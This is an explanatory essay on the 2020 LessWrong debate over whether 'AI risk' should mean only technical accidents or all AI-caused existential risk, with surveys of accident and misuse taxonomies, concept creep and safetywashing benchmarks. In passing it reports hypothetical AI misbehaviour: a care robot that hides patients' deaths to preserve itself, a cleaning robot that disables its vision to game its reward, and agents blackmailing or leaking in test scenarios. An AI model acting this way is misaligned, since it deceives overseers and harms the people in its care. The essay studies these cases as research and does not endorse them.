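# Should "AI risk" mean only technical accidents? The dispute over a narrow and a broad definition

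## How the dispute arose and what its terms mean

"AI risk" is the usual short name for the danger that artificial intelligence could do grave and lasting harm to humanity. People who work on AI safety use the phrase in two senses. In the broad sense, it means any existential risk that AI causes, whatever the route. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another outcome that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. In the narrow sense, "AI risk" means only technical accidents, that is, unintended harm caused by a technical failure in an AI system.

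The choice between these senses was openly debated in January 2020, in a comment thread on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI safety. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital cash and for work on decision theory, defended the broad sense. Matthew Barnett, a regular writer on the forum who later worked at the research group Epoch AI, defended the narrow one. Rohin Shah, whose newsletter started the thread, mostly sided with Barnett, but his reason was different. He thought listeners already understood the phrase in the narrow sense. Asya Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* introduced him as a fifth-year PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and he later moved to Google DeepMind.

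### The newsletter and its title

In 2019 Bergal and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-run consequences of AI, deliberately chose to interview researchers who were fairly optimistic that advanced AI would turn out safe. According to AI Impacts' *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*, the project explored arguments for expecting safety "by default". Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, listed five interviewees: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. Shah summarised four of the five conversations, including his own but not Davis's, in issue 80 of his *Alignment Newsletter*. He titled the issue "Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists". A longtermist gives great moral weight to the distant future, and here the word means roughly the people who already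 work on AI catastrophe for that reason.

Shah found that the four agreed on three points. They doubted the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought sudden leaps in capability unlikely. They expected the problem to become easier once researchers knew more and had powerful systems to learn from. They also expected ordinary machine learning researchers to try to fix the problem as evidence of it accumulated. Shah's own reason for expecting this was that nobody wants to build an AI system whose goals conflict with those of its makers. That reason is weaker for dangers such as weapons, which many people might want.

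Before raising his objection, Wei Dai asked Shah what machine learning researchers would do once an AI system had deliberately caused some visible harm. Shah expected that if everyone knew building artificial general intelligence carried a substantial risk of destroying the world, researchers would hold off until they had solved safety. By "solved" he meant that the system would not try to deceive people or work against them, whereas Wei Dai's higher standard also requires answers to philosophical problems. Wei Dai replied that in that case longtermists have reason to work on the problems Shah's standard leaves out, and Shah agreed. Wei Dai then pointed out that some existential risks would not affect everyone alive, such as those that lower the long-term value of the universe without killing everyone in the near term. Shah granted that these seemed more likely to him, all else equal, because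 people would care less about them.

Wei Dai thought these concessions did not fit the title. He wrote that Shah must have meant that *some forms* of AI risk might be solved without longtermists, and that it would be worth saying so somewhere. Dai had made the same complaint to Barnett not long before.

Shah did not accept the correction. He said he was optimistic about every type of AI safety problem that people had proposed, including the philosophical ones, although a week of conversations with AI governance researchers had made him less optimistic about races between developers. He also thought that most people would understand "AI risk" in the narrow sense. The dispute over the term is therefore partly independent of the dispute over how likely the risks are. Shah could have adopted the broad definition and kept his title, but he could not have kept the probability he gave in his interview,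 which covered only AI systems that work against humans, as he explained in comments under Bergal's post.

### One short term for two long ones

Wei Dai then wrote that there were two relatively clear terms, "technical accidental AI risk" and "AI-caused x-risk" (x-risk is short for existential risk), and that the dispute was over which of them plain "AI risk" should stand for. Shah largely agreed, but said that about five people reading the comments had two clear terms and everyone else used "a confusing mishmash". He was sceptical of settling on definitions and then getting the rest of the world to follow, and preferred to use words the way other people already did.

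Barnett put the narrow view more bluntly, saying that "AI risk" is just shorthand for accidental technical AI risk. He wanted the community to adopt that meaning as a norm and use more precise words for everything else. He feared, among other harms, that a broader term would become a buzzword. Wei Dai wanted "AI risk" to keep meaning existential risk from AI in general, with more precise words for particular kinds. He suggested coining a new abbreviation for people who tire of typing "technical accidental AI risk". They disagreed about what "AI risk" should mean without a qualifier, and so about who would need a longer term, but neither wanted to stop anyone from discussing any of the dangers.

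In the narrow definition, Barnett mostly used "technical" to mean specific, mathematical and clear in the language of computer science, which is broader than "related to machine learning". For example, he counted updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice that draws on a good deal of philosophy, as technical. He never defined "accidental", but he used it to exclude what he called intentional risks. He also wanted to exclude philosophical failures, meaning catastrophes that happen because people or AI systems get a question of value or reasoning wrong. Wei Dai wanted to include those failures, provided that "the consequences of the failures flow through AI".

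Shah's version of the narrow sense differed a little from Barnett's, and nobody in the thread remarked on it. Shah expected most listeners to think of an AI system "optimizing for goals that are not our own". Under Bergal's post he spelled out the idea: the system is trying to accomplish one thing, humans want another, and the difference brings them into conflict. Suppose that the software running a national power grid misjudges the state of a transmission line and blacks out the country. That is a technical accident on Barnett's wording. It falls outside Shah's, because the software has no rival goal. (Neither wording sets a minimum size for the harm, either. The thread was about catastrophe throughout, so the fair reading is that all three men had existential harm in mind.)

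### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Before the thread began, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had defined accidents in machine learning as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a real-world AI system badly. The paper sorted accidents by the point at which the design goes wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

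- The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for cleaning fast knocks over a vase on the way. A robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes disables its own vision, so that it finds none.
- The designer may know the right objective but find it too expensive to check often. The robot ought to ask people before it throws out something they might own, and it can ask only now and then.
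- The objective may be right and the learning may still go badly. The robot tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or carries habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues chose small examples because they thought accidents could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that such extreme scenarios could lead to needless and imprecise speculation. They left privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy to others. They also noted in parentheses that public discussions often call work on reducing accident risk "AI safety". So in 2016 people were already using a general term for accidents alone, though the term was "AI safety" rather than "AI risk".

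Their wording leaves open whether harm caused by negligence counts as an accident. In the abstract, an accident is "unintended" behaviour, while in the overview of research problems it produces "unexpected" results. If a company foresees a failure, hopes to escape it and releases the product anyway, the harm is unintended but not unexpected. Participants in a later LessWrong discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, debated whether this kind of negligence counts as an accident, among other points. Shah commented there that, for a product a company has put on the market, the word does not excuse anybody, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Outside such cases, he agreed that "accident" suggests nobody is at fault.

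Misuse is harm that someone brings about on purpose with an AI system. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that dividing risks into misuse and accidents had become the prevailing approach, and argued that it missed a good deal. They added structural risk, which arises from the incentives and competition around AI. The three differ in whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. Misuse could be prevented by changing the malicious user's behaviour, and an accident by a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. With a structural risk, changing any one person's behaviour would do little to reduce the danger. Their main example is nuclear deterrence. If AI made it possible to track missile submarines that were once safe from detection, a state might fear for its ability to retaliate and escalate first in a crisis, even though nobody had misused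 the technology and every system had worked as designed.

The vocabulary has shifted since the thread. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divide the risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment is when the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake is when it causes harm without knowing that it will. (They use "know" very loosely, so that it includes a bias the system has learned as a kind of instinct.) They do not use "accident" as a heading, and they warn that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) keeps the word "accident" but limits it to roughly what Shah and colleagues call mistakes, and treats misalignment separately. A reader who learned the word there would not apply it to a machine that knowingly pursues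 a goal of its own, which is the case Shah had in mind in 2020. The term "technical accidental AI risk" is therefore less clear now than when Wei Dai described it as relatively clear.

### Four cases

The table applies the two definitions to four invented cases, on the assumption that each ends in an existential catastrophe.

| Case | Broad sense | Narrow sense |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system pursues a goal that its developers did not want | Covered | Covered |
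| A group uses AI to build a weapon | Covered | Not covered |
| Rival firms cut their safety work to keep pace with one another | Covered | Covered only if a technical failure follows |
| An AI system faithfully obeys people who hold a mistaken moral view | Covered | Not covered |

Everyone treats the unwanted goal as the central case, and the word "accidental" plainly excludes the weapon. The rival firms are harder to classify. If competition leads a firm to rush its testing and release a misaligned system, the last step toward catastrophe is a technical accident, so Barnett's definition covers it. If instead the firms' products all work as specified but together push governments into a war that none of them wanted, there is no technical failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that the misuse and accident perspectives tend to look only at the last step in the causal chain, and whether Barnett's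 definition covers the rival firms does depend on that step.

In the case of the mistaken moral view, the disaster is in one sense an accident, because the people giving the orders think they are doing good. But the word "technical" excludes the case, because the system did what they asked and no engineer made an error. Wei Dai raised a messier variant, in which AI systems come up with moral arguments that are wrong but psychologically convincing, and people who believe these arguments order their AIs to do terrible things. He placed it in a large grey area between accident and misuse, and saw no point in deciding which it was.

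### How the thread ended

Barnett wrote that Wei Dai had "mostly convinced" him, chiefly with the historical argument that early writers had used the phrase broadly. He was still somewhat apprehensive about using it for every type of risk that might arise from AI, because he thought vague philosophical debate had already done the field more harm than good. When Wei Dai compared the narrow definition to defining "apple" as "red apple", Barnett agreed that this was troubling but still worried about what other people would do with a wider term. By his last comments, he had begun to suspect that people should really be arguing about terms that are not self-explanatory.

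Shah did not change his position. He had said he would support clearer terminology if everyone could agree on it, but that he doubted they would. The participants in the thread did not agree on a shared rule.

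## The case for the narrow definition: a broad term would be diluted

Barnett defended the narrow definition mostly by pointing to the consequences of a broad one. He expected "AI risk" to become less useful if people also used it for philosophical failures and deliberate harm, and he listed five things that might go wrong. Wei Dai answered all five, but some of the answers were much better than others.

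### Five predicted harms

Barnett's list began with ordinary conversation, where he thought people would no longer know what a speaker meant by "AI risk". Wei Dai replied that the phrase could stand for existential risk from AI in general, and anyone who meant a particular kind could name it. This reply works because a word can be general without being ambiguous. If someone says "I own a vehicle", the listener doesn't know whether it is a lorry or a bicycle, but does know that this detail is missing. The trouble with Shah's newsletter title was instead that Shah used the term in one sense and Wei Dai read it in another. Any single convention, including Barnett's, would have prevented that.

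Barnett also feared that "AI risk" would become a buzzword like "the Singularity". That term named the moment when machine intelligence starts to change the world faster than people can foresee, but writers later attached it to all sorts of predictions. Wei Dai asked what exactly he had in mind, since people could use "AI risk" for projects unrelated to existential risk from AI whichever definition the field adopted. That is true, because no forum can control how companies use a phrase, but Barnett could have answered that a narrow definition makes the abuse easier to spot. Still, his definition is not obviously the stricter one. The broad sense requires existential harm, whereas "technical accident" sets no minimum, so once people forget that the thread was about catastrophe, the phrase would cover even minor accidents, such as a robot bumping into a door.

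Barnett's next worry was that journalists would project the story of the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer system turns on humanity, onto "AI risk", with the excuse that even researchers admit the term can mean many things. Wei Dai replied that Terminator scenarios are cases of accidental technical AI risk, just not very realistic ones. This is his best reply, because the makers of the fictional system did not intend it to attack them, so the narrow definition covers the film's plot.

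Barnett then objected to grouping many kinds of risk together, because outsiders might conclude that all attempts to reduce "AI risk" are equally worthwhile. Wei Dai replied that technical accidents already differ in how much attention they deserve, and asked why that didn't worry Barnett. This reply weakens Barnett's argument but doesn't refute it. The narrow category is uneven too, since it can include both research on a cleaning robot that breaks vases and research on systems that deceive their overseers. But a broader category can be more uneven. A donor who has decided to give money to "AI risk" has more ways to choose badly if the term also covers arms control and moral philosophy.

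Finally, Barnett predicted that machine learning researchers would come to distrust people who work on AI risk, because people worried about the Terminator would use the same words. Wei Dai referred him back to the answer about Terminator stories. In the form Barnett gave it, this argument fails along with the earlier one, because a narrow definition would not separate the two groups. Barnett turned next to a better version of the worry, that researchers distrust a field that looks like philosophy or politics.

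### What "technical" and "accidental" do for a listener

Barnett conceded most of the argument, but in the same comment he argued for the words "technical" and "accidental". His impression was that people who hear a problem called "technical" generally hold back a strong opinion until they know a lot about it. He thought "accidental" reduces the risk that people's political biases take over, presumably because no one causes an accident on purpose.

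Barnett drew comparisons with other fields. Physicists sometimes get frustrated with arguments about the interpretation of quantum mechanics, because many people suppose that a philosophical question needs no knowledge of physics. Economists stress their models and data because many outsiders think economics is high-status opinion with mathematics added. Many technology workers dislike "machine learning" as a buzzword, and Barnett put this down partly to people equating it with AI instead of statistics, which let those who knew no statistics feel they could understand it. He complained that most discussion of AI in academic philosophy was about consciousness, intentionality and whether machines should have rights. He liked being able to tell people that his own community worked on concrete problems that required neither much abstract philosophy nor political advocacy.

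This is plausible, but it rests on Barnett's impressions, and most of the comparisons are about what to emphasize. A physicist who wants a better conversation can explain the calculations without redefining "quantum mechanics" to leave out its interpretation. Only the machine learning example depends on what a word means.

Barnett's only testimony came from Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who had written that he had drawn much closer to the community over the previous few years. Among other factors, Aaronson said that "the AI-risk folks" had begun to publish research papers he found interesting, some with problems approachable enough that he could imagine working on them himself. He noted that this began around the time his former student Paul Christiano left quantum computing for AI-risk research. Barnett guessed that Aaronson changed his mind because many people had started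 to talk about technical risks from AI, after earlier presenting the subject as a philosophical problem or a matter of stopping bad actors.

Aaronson's own account is a little different. He mentioned papers with problems to work on, which are a change in the work itself and only indirectly a change in how people talked about it. He also called the field simply "AI-risk", without either of Barnett's adjectives. If anything, the example suggests that good technical papers do more than word choice to attract a scientist from another field.

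Barnett's positive case has a further difficulty. The words "technical" and "accidental" can only influence listeners who hear them, and under the narrow definition a speaker says "AI risk" and leaves both words implied. This doesn't help newcomers who don't know the convention, and Barnett himself reported that outsiders tend to assume neither. His reasons therefore support using the long phrase. He recommended adding the two words "whenever we can" in his first comment, which is sound advice under either definition.

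### Two proposals to speak of accidents

Lee Sharkey had made a fuller case for the word "accident" in a 2017 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He used Amodei and colleagues' definition and applied it to accidents of any severity. His examples included a crash caused by a self-driving car's algorithm, a housekeeping robot that cooks the cat because its owner told it to cook something for dinner, and the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. He also included a far more severe case, the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence that wrecks the world to make paperclips.

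Sharkey expected three groups to respond well to the word "accident". Many sceptics of superintelligence worry about smaller failures, and they could agree with the AI safety community that accidents need preventing, even if they disagreed about how large an accident to consider. Newcomers would learn from the word that nobody has to be malicious, and could reach the idea of a catastrophe by small steps from events that have already happened. Officials in hierarchical organisations, who might look foolish if they raised human extinction at a meeting, could discuss accidents in general, which would include the largest ones unless somebody excluded them. Sharkey also appealed to the habits of engineers, who talk about car accidents and bridge collapses and would find "car risk" strangely vague.

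Sharkey's aims were close to Barnett's, but he came to a different conclusion about "AI risk". He noticed that people in AI safety often used the phrase only for catastrophic accidents, and he called this use inaccurate and a source of needless quarrels. A sceptic who calls "AI risk" overblown may doubt only the most severe risks but seem to dismiss all of them. Sharkey proposed saying "AI accidents" for accidents and keeping "AI risk" for its general senses. His position on the wording was therefore closer to Wei Dai's than to Barnett's in their later dispute.

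The sharpest objection in the comments was that the new wording would win agreement by blurring the question. One commenter wrote that AI researchers already care about accidents such as car crashes, and might welcome a call to prevent "AI accidents" with only those in mind. The commenter foresaw a motte-and-bailey, in which somebody makes a bold claim and, when attacked, retreats to a modest one that nobody disputes. Here the modest claim is that people should prevent accidents, and the bold one is the specific long-term programme on artificial general intelligence associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This objection seriously weakens Sharkey's point about officials, because he counted it as an advantage that the largest accidents come onto the agenda without anyone proposing them, and the commenter was complaining about exactly that.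 A committee that approves work on "AI accidents" may have approved much less than the proposal's drafters think.

Another commenter thought the word "accident" would be diluted too. The commenter said that chemists had rebranded their work as nanotechnology when there was money in it, and that computer science departments would do the same with AI accidents. Most of robotics could qualify, since robots often crash into things. A defender of the proposal thought this unlikely and added that "AI risk" was worse at keeping areas of work distinct. Another objection was that accidents are departures from a system's normal behaviour, whereas the central fear about advanced AI is that its normal behaviour will be destructive.

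A later LessWrong post, *Proposal*, recommended the smaller change of describing the risk from unaligned AI as a type of accident risk, in the same sense as an industrial accident. The label would be used alongside "existential risk", chiefly to tell people that the worry is not about misuse. In the post's imagined dialogue, Bob says he is worried about existential risk from AI, and Alice keeps guessing that he means misuse. He tries to explain with nuclear explosions and instrumental convergence (the idea that very different goals give an AI system the same reasons to seek power), and she ends up with about a 10% chance of looking into the matter. When Bob instead says "accident risk", Alice thinks at once of car crashes and laboratory testing, and the chance rises to about 30%.

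The author made up both percentages, so they express a hope about the wording and aren't evidence that it works. The comparison with heavy machinery is more substantial. Nobody lets a factory run a dangerous machine because its designer means well or has a brilliant safety plan, and the author wanted AI developers to face the same demand for outside risk management. Some commenters liked the label as a way to help the general public grasp the issue. One of them granted that "accident" wrongly implies that things are safe by default and only occasionally go wrong. Another thought the situation sounded more like a war, because the danger comes from an opponent with its own aims.

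A reader of Sharkey's essay suggested testing the two framings on AI researchers in the next survey. The results would be the right kind of evidence for all the claims in this part of the argument, and neither Sharkey nor Barnett had such evidence.

### The spread of "AI safety"

Barnett fears that a broad term would be diluted, and something similar has already happened to a closely related word. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argued in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety", as people apply it to AI, has undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm. A concept creeps vertically when it takes in milder cases and horizontally when it takes in new kinds of case. "Bullying", for example, began in the 1970s as a term for intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It later spread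 vertically to unrepeated and unintentional acts, and horizontally to adults in workplaces and to messages online.

Fearnley and Habli took their baseline definition of safety from safety science, the discipline behind engineering standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems. In that definition, safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health mostly means death, injury and serious psychological damage. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm and its severity, and what counts as acceptable varies by industry and application.

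Compared with this baseline, "AI safety" has spread horizontally to existential risk, which safety engineers did not traditionally deal with, and to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software and the erosion of democratic institutions. It has spread vertically to emotional wellbeing, including the effects of chatbots on lonely or anxious users. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this spread to the technology. AI systems hold open-ended conversations and operate across whole societies, so they cause harms that older machines could not, and people need words for those harms.

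Several of the drawbacks Fearnley and Habli describe resemble Barnett's list. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the summit's declaration stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also being responsible for discrimination and layoffs. Fearnley and Habli also report that the field is divided, with some researchers on safe and responsible AI not wanting to be associated with the movements behind existential risk. They see benefits in a wider concept too, since it encourages people to look at more of the ways a system can do harm and requires developers who write a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use) to specify which harms they mean. They decline to judge whether the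 expansion is progress or regress overall.

They quote government papers, think tanks and researchers who use "safety" broadly, but they do not count how common each use is or compare samples from different years. They also acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety, so some of the "creep" is a difference between two fields rather than a change within one. The examples show that influential people now use "AI safety" very broadly, but not how quickly that happened.

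Barnett wanted to prevent this kind of widening, but his central case is itself a product of it if engineering practice is the baseline. That case is an AI system that escapes human control and causes an irreversible catastrophe, which Fearnley and Habli give as an example of horizontal creep.

### Safetywashing

A different worry is that a loose term lets people present ordinary progress in AI as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the field's benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, allow this. If scores on a "safety" benchmark rise whenever a model becomes generally more capable, a developer can train a larger model and advertise the result as safety work.

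The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They converted the models' results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning to a common scale, then found the weighted combination along which the models differed most (the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation). Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation near 100% means that more capable models nearly always look safer, and a negative one means that they tend to look less safe. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated anything under 40% as low.

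| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer; used to measure alignment | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; used in research on overseeing AI | 77.7% |
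| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that would help to make biological weapons | −87.5% |

By their reckoning, around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, shows how this can happen without anybody cheating. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. It breaks down into two parts:

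Brier score = calibration error + refinement

Refinement is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. It shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose a model always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score, which adds squared calibration error to refinement, is 0 + 0.24. A second model always claims 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, yet its score is much better, at 0.0025 + 0.09. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated at 95.5% with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone.

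A high correlation shows that a property is likely to improve anyway as models improve, not that it is unimportant. The authors also point out that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. The models they studied are now more than two years old, and later studies make their findings less clear-cut.

The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models alike. Safety benchmarks often did not, and pairs for bias, for refusing harmful requests, or for detecting unsafe content frequently had correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another, though the relation to capability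 was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the judge predicted their agreement better than whether they shared a concept. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept like bias may have several parts that need not be correlated. The finding still matters to the debate about dilution, because two developers can both report a "bias" score and have measured nearly unrelated things.

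Tests of agents, AI systems that use tools and act over many steps, give similarly conflicting results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and got three different rankings. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but last on R-Judge at recognising harmless records as harmless. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts failed attempts at harm as safe, which raises weak models' scores. The paper also compared models' general knowledge with their behaviour outside these benchmarks. In the original set of about 20 models, more knowledgeable models did better at ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). With 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16. Wang and colleagues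 call their analyses exploratory, and the weaker correlation supports that caution.

Two reviews found weaknesses across AI safety benchmarking. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 tests of agents' behaviour and concluded that the field covers many risks but lacks mature methods. It also noted preliminary signs in several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and urged their designers to borrow from established risk management and measurement theory.

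### Would a narrower definition have prevented this?

The history of the term "AI safety" is close to a test of Barnett's proposal, because the term started with a narrow meaning and did not keep it. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that people often used it for work on accidents, and safety engineers had a narrow definition long before that. But in 2023 the discussion paper for the British summit listed bias and labour market disruption among the concerns of safe AI.

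Some narrow definitions last because using them loosely has consequences. Engineers still work to IEC 61508, and companies use compliance with it as evidence that they have met their legal duties. A norm among forum writers has no such backing. It also would not address the cause that Fearnley and Habli consider most important, because the new harms would still exist and people would still look for a short name for them. The narrow sense would not reassure researchers who keep their distance from existential risk, because it would still cover extinction caused by a misaligned machine, which is the part Barnett wanted to keep.

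Safetywashing fits his proposal even less well. The benchmarks most open to it in 2024 measured alignment, truthfulness and the oversight of advanced systems, all of which are topics in research on technical accidents. More capable models looked less safe on tests of jailbreaks and weapons knowledge, but those tests mainly concern misuse, which the narrow definition leaves out. Some tests of unintended behaviour, such as those for sycophancy and the MACHIAVELLI games, were not open to safetywashing either. Still, dropping misuse would have removed some of the field's most resistant measures while leaving many of the most vulnerable in place.

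Ren and colleagues proposed a different kind of narrow definition. Within machine learning research, they would define AI safety as a set of goals that researchers can show, by measurement, to be distinct from general progress in capability. This definition is at least as technical as anything Barnett asked for, and it addresses safetywashing directly. However, it does not separate accidents from misuse, and the later studies suggest that it would be hard to apply, because the measured relation to capability depends on the benchmark, the scoring method and the set of models.

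Ren and colleagues were also pessimistic about norms, and Barnett's remedy was a community norm. Their example is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Some of its questions give the model too little information to answer, so a biased model will guess from a stereotype. Others supply the missing information, and the BBQ paper clearly presented these as an ordinary question-answering exercise for comparison. Scores on the comparison questions correlated with capability at 76.8%, and Ren and colleagues complained that prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, still reported such scores as safety results. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other tests of bias. BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result that companies published with a new model.

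## The case for the broad definition: a narrow term would hide other risks

When a speaker uses "AI risk" to mean only technical accidents, listeners who understand the phrase broadly hear a claim about accidents as a claim about every way AI could ruin the future, so a reassuring claim reassures them too much. Wei Dai made this complaint about the title of Shah's newsletter. Similarly, when a company accurately reports a good score on one bias benchmark, many readers will take it as good news about bias in general.

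### Shah's 90%

In the newsletter, Shah wrote that there was around a 90% chance that AI "would not cause x-risk without additional intervention by longtermists". Taken alone, the sentence covers weapons, wars and moral mistakes as well as machines with hostile goals, but his reasons are much narrower. He expected AI systems to use concepts people can understand, at least until they were far more intelligent than humans, which would make them easier to oversee. He also expected gradual progress. He put the chance of doom at 70% if progress came in a sudden leap instead, though he was much less sure of that number than of his others. These are reasons to think that people will keep control of their AI systems, and they have little to do with how people might use those systems.

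Suppose, for illustration, that technical accidents carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and all other routes together carry an independent 10%. The chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the total risk is 19%. Someone who hears "90% safe" and applies it to AI as a whole therefore underestimates the risk by about half. If the risks were not independent, the total could range from 10%, if the two kinds of catastrophe always happened together, to 20%, if they never did.

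These are not Shah's numbers. He told Wei Dai that he was also optimistic about the other types of problem, so he may have thought they added little risk. But nobody could learn that from the 90% figure, because another researcher could give the same figure for accidents while expecting a war.

Some of Shah's reasons also apply less well to other dangers. He thought developers had little to gain from racing, because going slightly faster would bring each of them slightly more power but also slightly more risk of extinction, which isn't worth it. This reasoning holds only if developers would share in the harm, and they wouldn't if the danger harmed no one now alive.

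Definitions can affect forecasts. In the same issue of the newsletter, Shah reported Paul Christiano's estimate that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could reduce the loss to 5%. These figures measure lost value, not the probability of disaster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more pessimistic, and Shah suggested that one reason might be its broader view of the problem. It had at one time defined an aligned AI as one that produces good outcomes when run, while Christiano's definition required only that the AI try to do what people want. Shah thought the main disagreement was about whether trial and error would work, but two people who agreed about every scenario could still report different risks if they used these two definitions.

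Reassuring claims are less likely to mislead under the broad definition. If the total risk from AI is 5%, the risk from accidents can't be higher, so the claim remains true when a listener applies it only to accidents. If 5% is the risk from accidents alone, the claim may be false when a listener applies it to everything. For alarming claims, the narrow definition is safer. If the risk from accidents is at least 20%, so is the total, but giving 20% as the total may badly mislead a listener who thinks only of accidents. Shah's title and estimate were both reassuring, so the objection to the narrow definition fully applies to them. Stating which dangers the estimate covered would have answered the objection under either definition.

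### What warning shots would leave unsolved

Wei Dai also argued from Shah's optimism instead of disputing it. Shah expected warning shots, failures that alarm people without destroying them. Another commenter in the thread compared these to the Chernobyl disaster, which frightened the public and the nuclear industry into making reactors much safer, but doubted that a comparable AI failure would come in time. The commenter reasoned that a system able to cause that much fear might be close to one that nobody could control. Shah thought a smaller event might be enough. He imagined a robot that cares for elderly people and pretends, to preserve itself, that they are all well, until someone dies and the deception is discovered.

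Wei Dai was not sure that people would respond. He compared AI developers with the energy industry, much of which has ignored or played down warnings about the future risks of some forms of energy. AI would probably bring huge profits and clear benefits, and the early disasters might look tolerable in comparison. Shah replied that catastrophic climate change doesn't much affect the heads of energy companies personally, whereas an existential catastrophe from AI affects everyone. He conceded that his story needs people to draw the right lesson, which is that running a program might kill all humans, not merely that it might repeat the last accident.

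But if Shah is right that developers will wait until they have met his standard of safety, the problems it covers, deception and hostility, will be solved whether or not longtermists work on them. Longtermists' extra effort would then add little on those problems. It would add more on problems that developers could leave unsolved while still meeting the standard, such as how to prevent an obedient AI system from carrying out the wishes of people with terrible values. The more confident someone is about warning shots, the stronger the reason to work on these other problems. Shah accepted this argument.

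The narrow definition makes it hard to advise longtermists to work on other risks from AI. The advice becomes that others will probably solve "AI risk", so longtermists should work on something else, which has no familiar name. A student or donor could reasonably take this as advice to leave the subject. Under the broad definition, the same advice is to move to a different part of AI risk.

However, this argument depends on developers heeding the warnings. People who expect developers to ignore them still have good reason to work on deception and hostility, so the narrow term leaves out less of what they think needs attention.

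### A list of thirty-five sources

Wei Dai had already tried to list all the main routes to catastrophe in *The Main Sources of AI Risk*, which he put together in a couple of hours. The list began with 26 entries. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, offered to maintain it and became its co-author in January 2020, and by the end of August 2021 it had 35. It was meant to be complete enough that, as far as anyone could tell, avoiding everything on it would mostly eliminate existential risk from AI.

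The entries include:

- faults in the system, such as wrongly specified goals, or a coding error that puts a minus sign in front of whatever the system is supposed to maximise;
- philosophical errors, such as a mistaken theory of ethics, or fixing today's idea of what is good before people have had time to improve it;
- harm from the people in control, such as the deliberate corruption of human values, or an ideological group that uses AI to impose its values on everyone else;
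- social and economic pressures, such as a race between developers, or humans slowly losing influence because they can't compete with machines.

Barnett's definition clearly covers the first group. It covers some of the others only when they lead to a technical failure.

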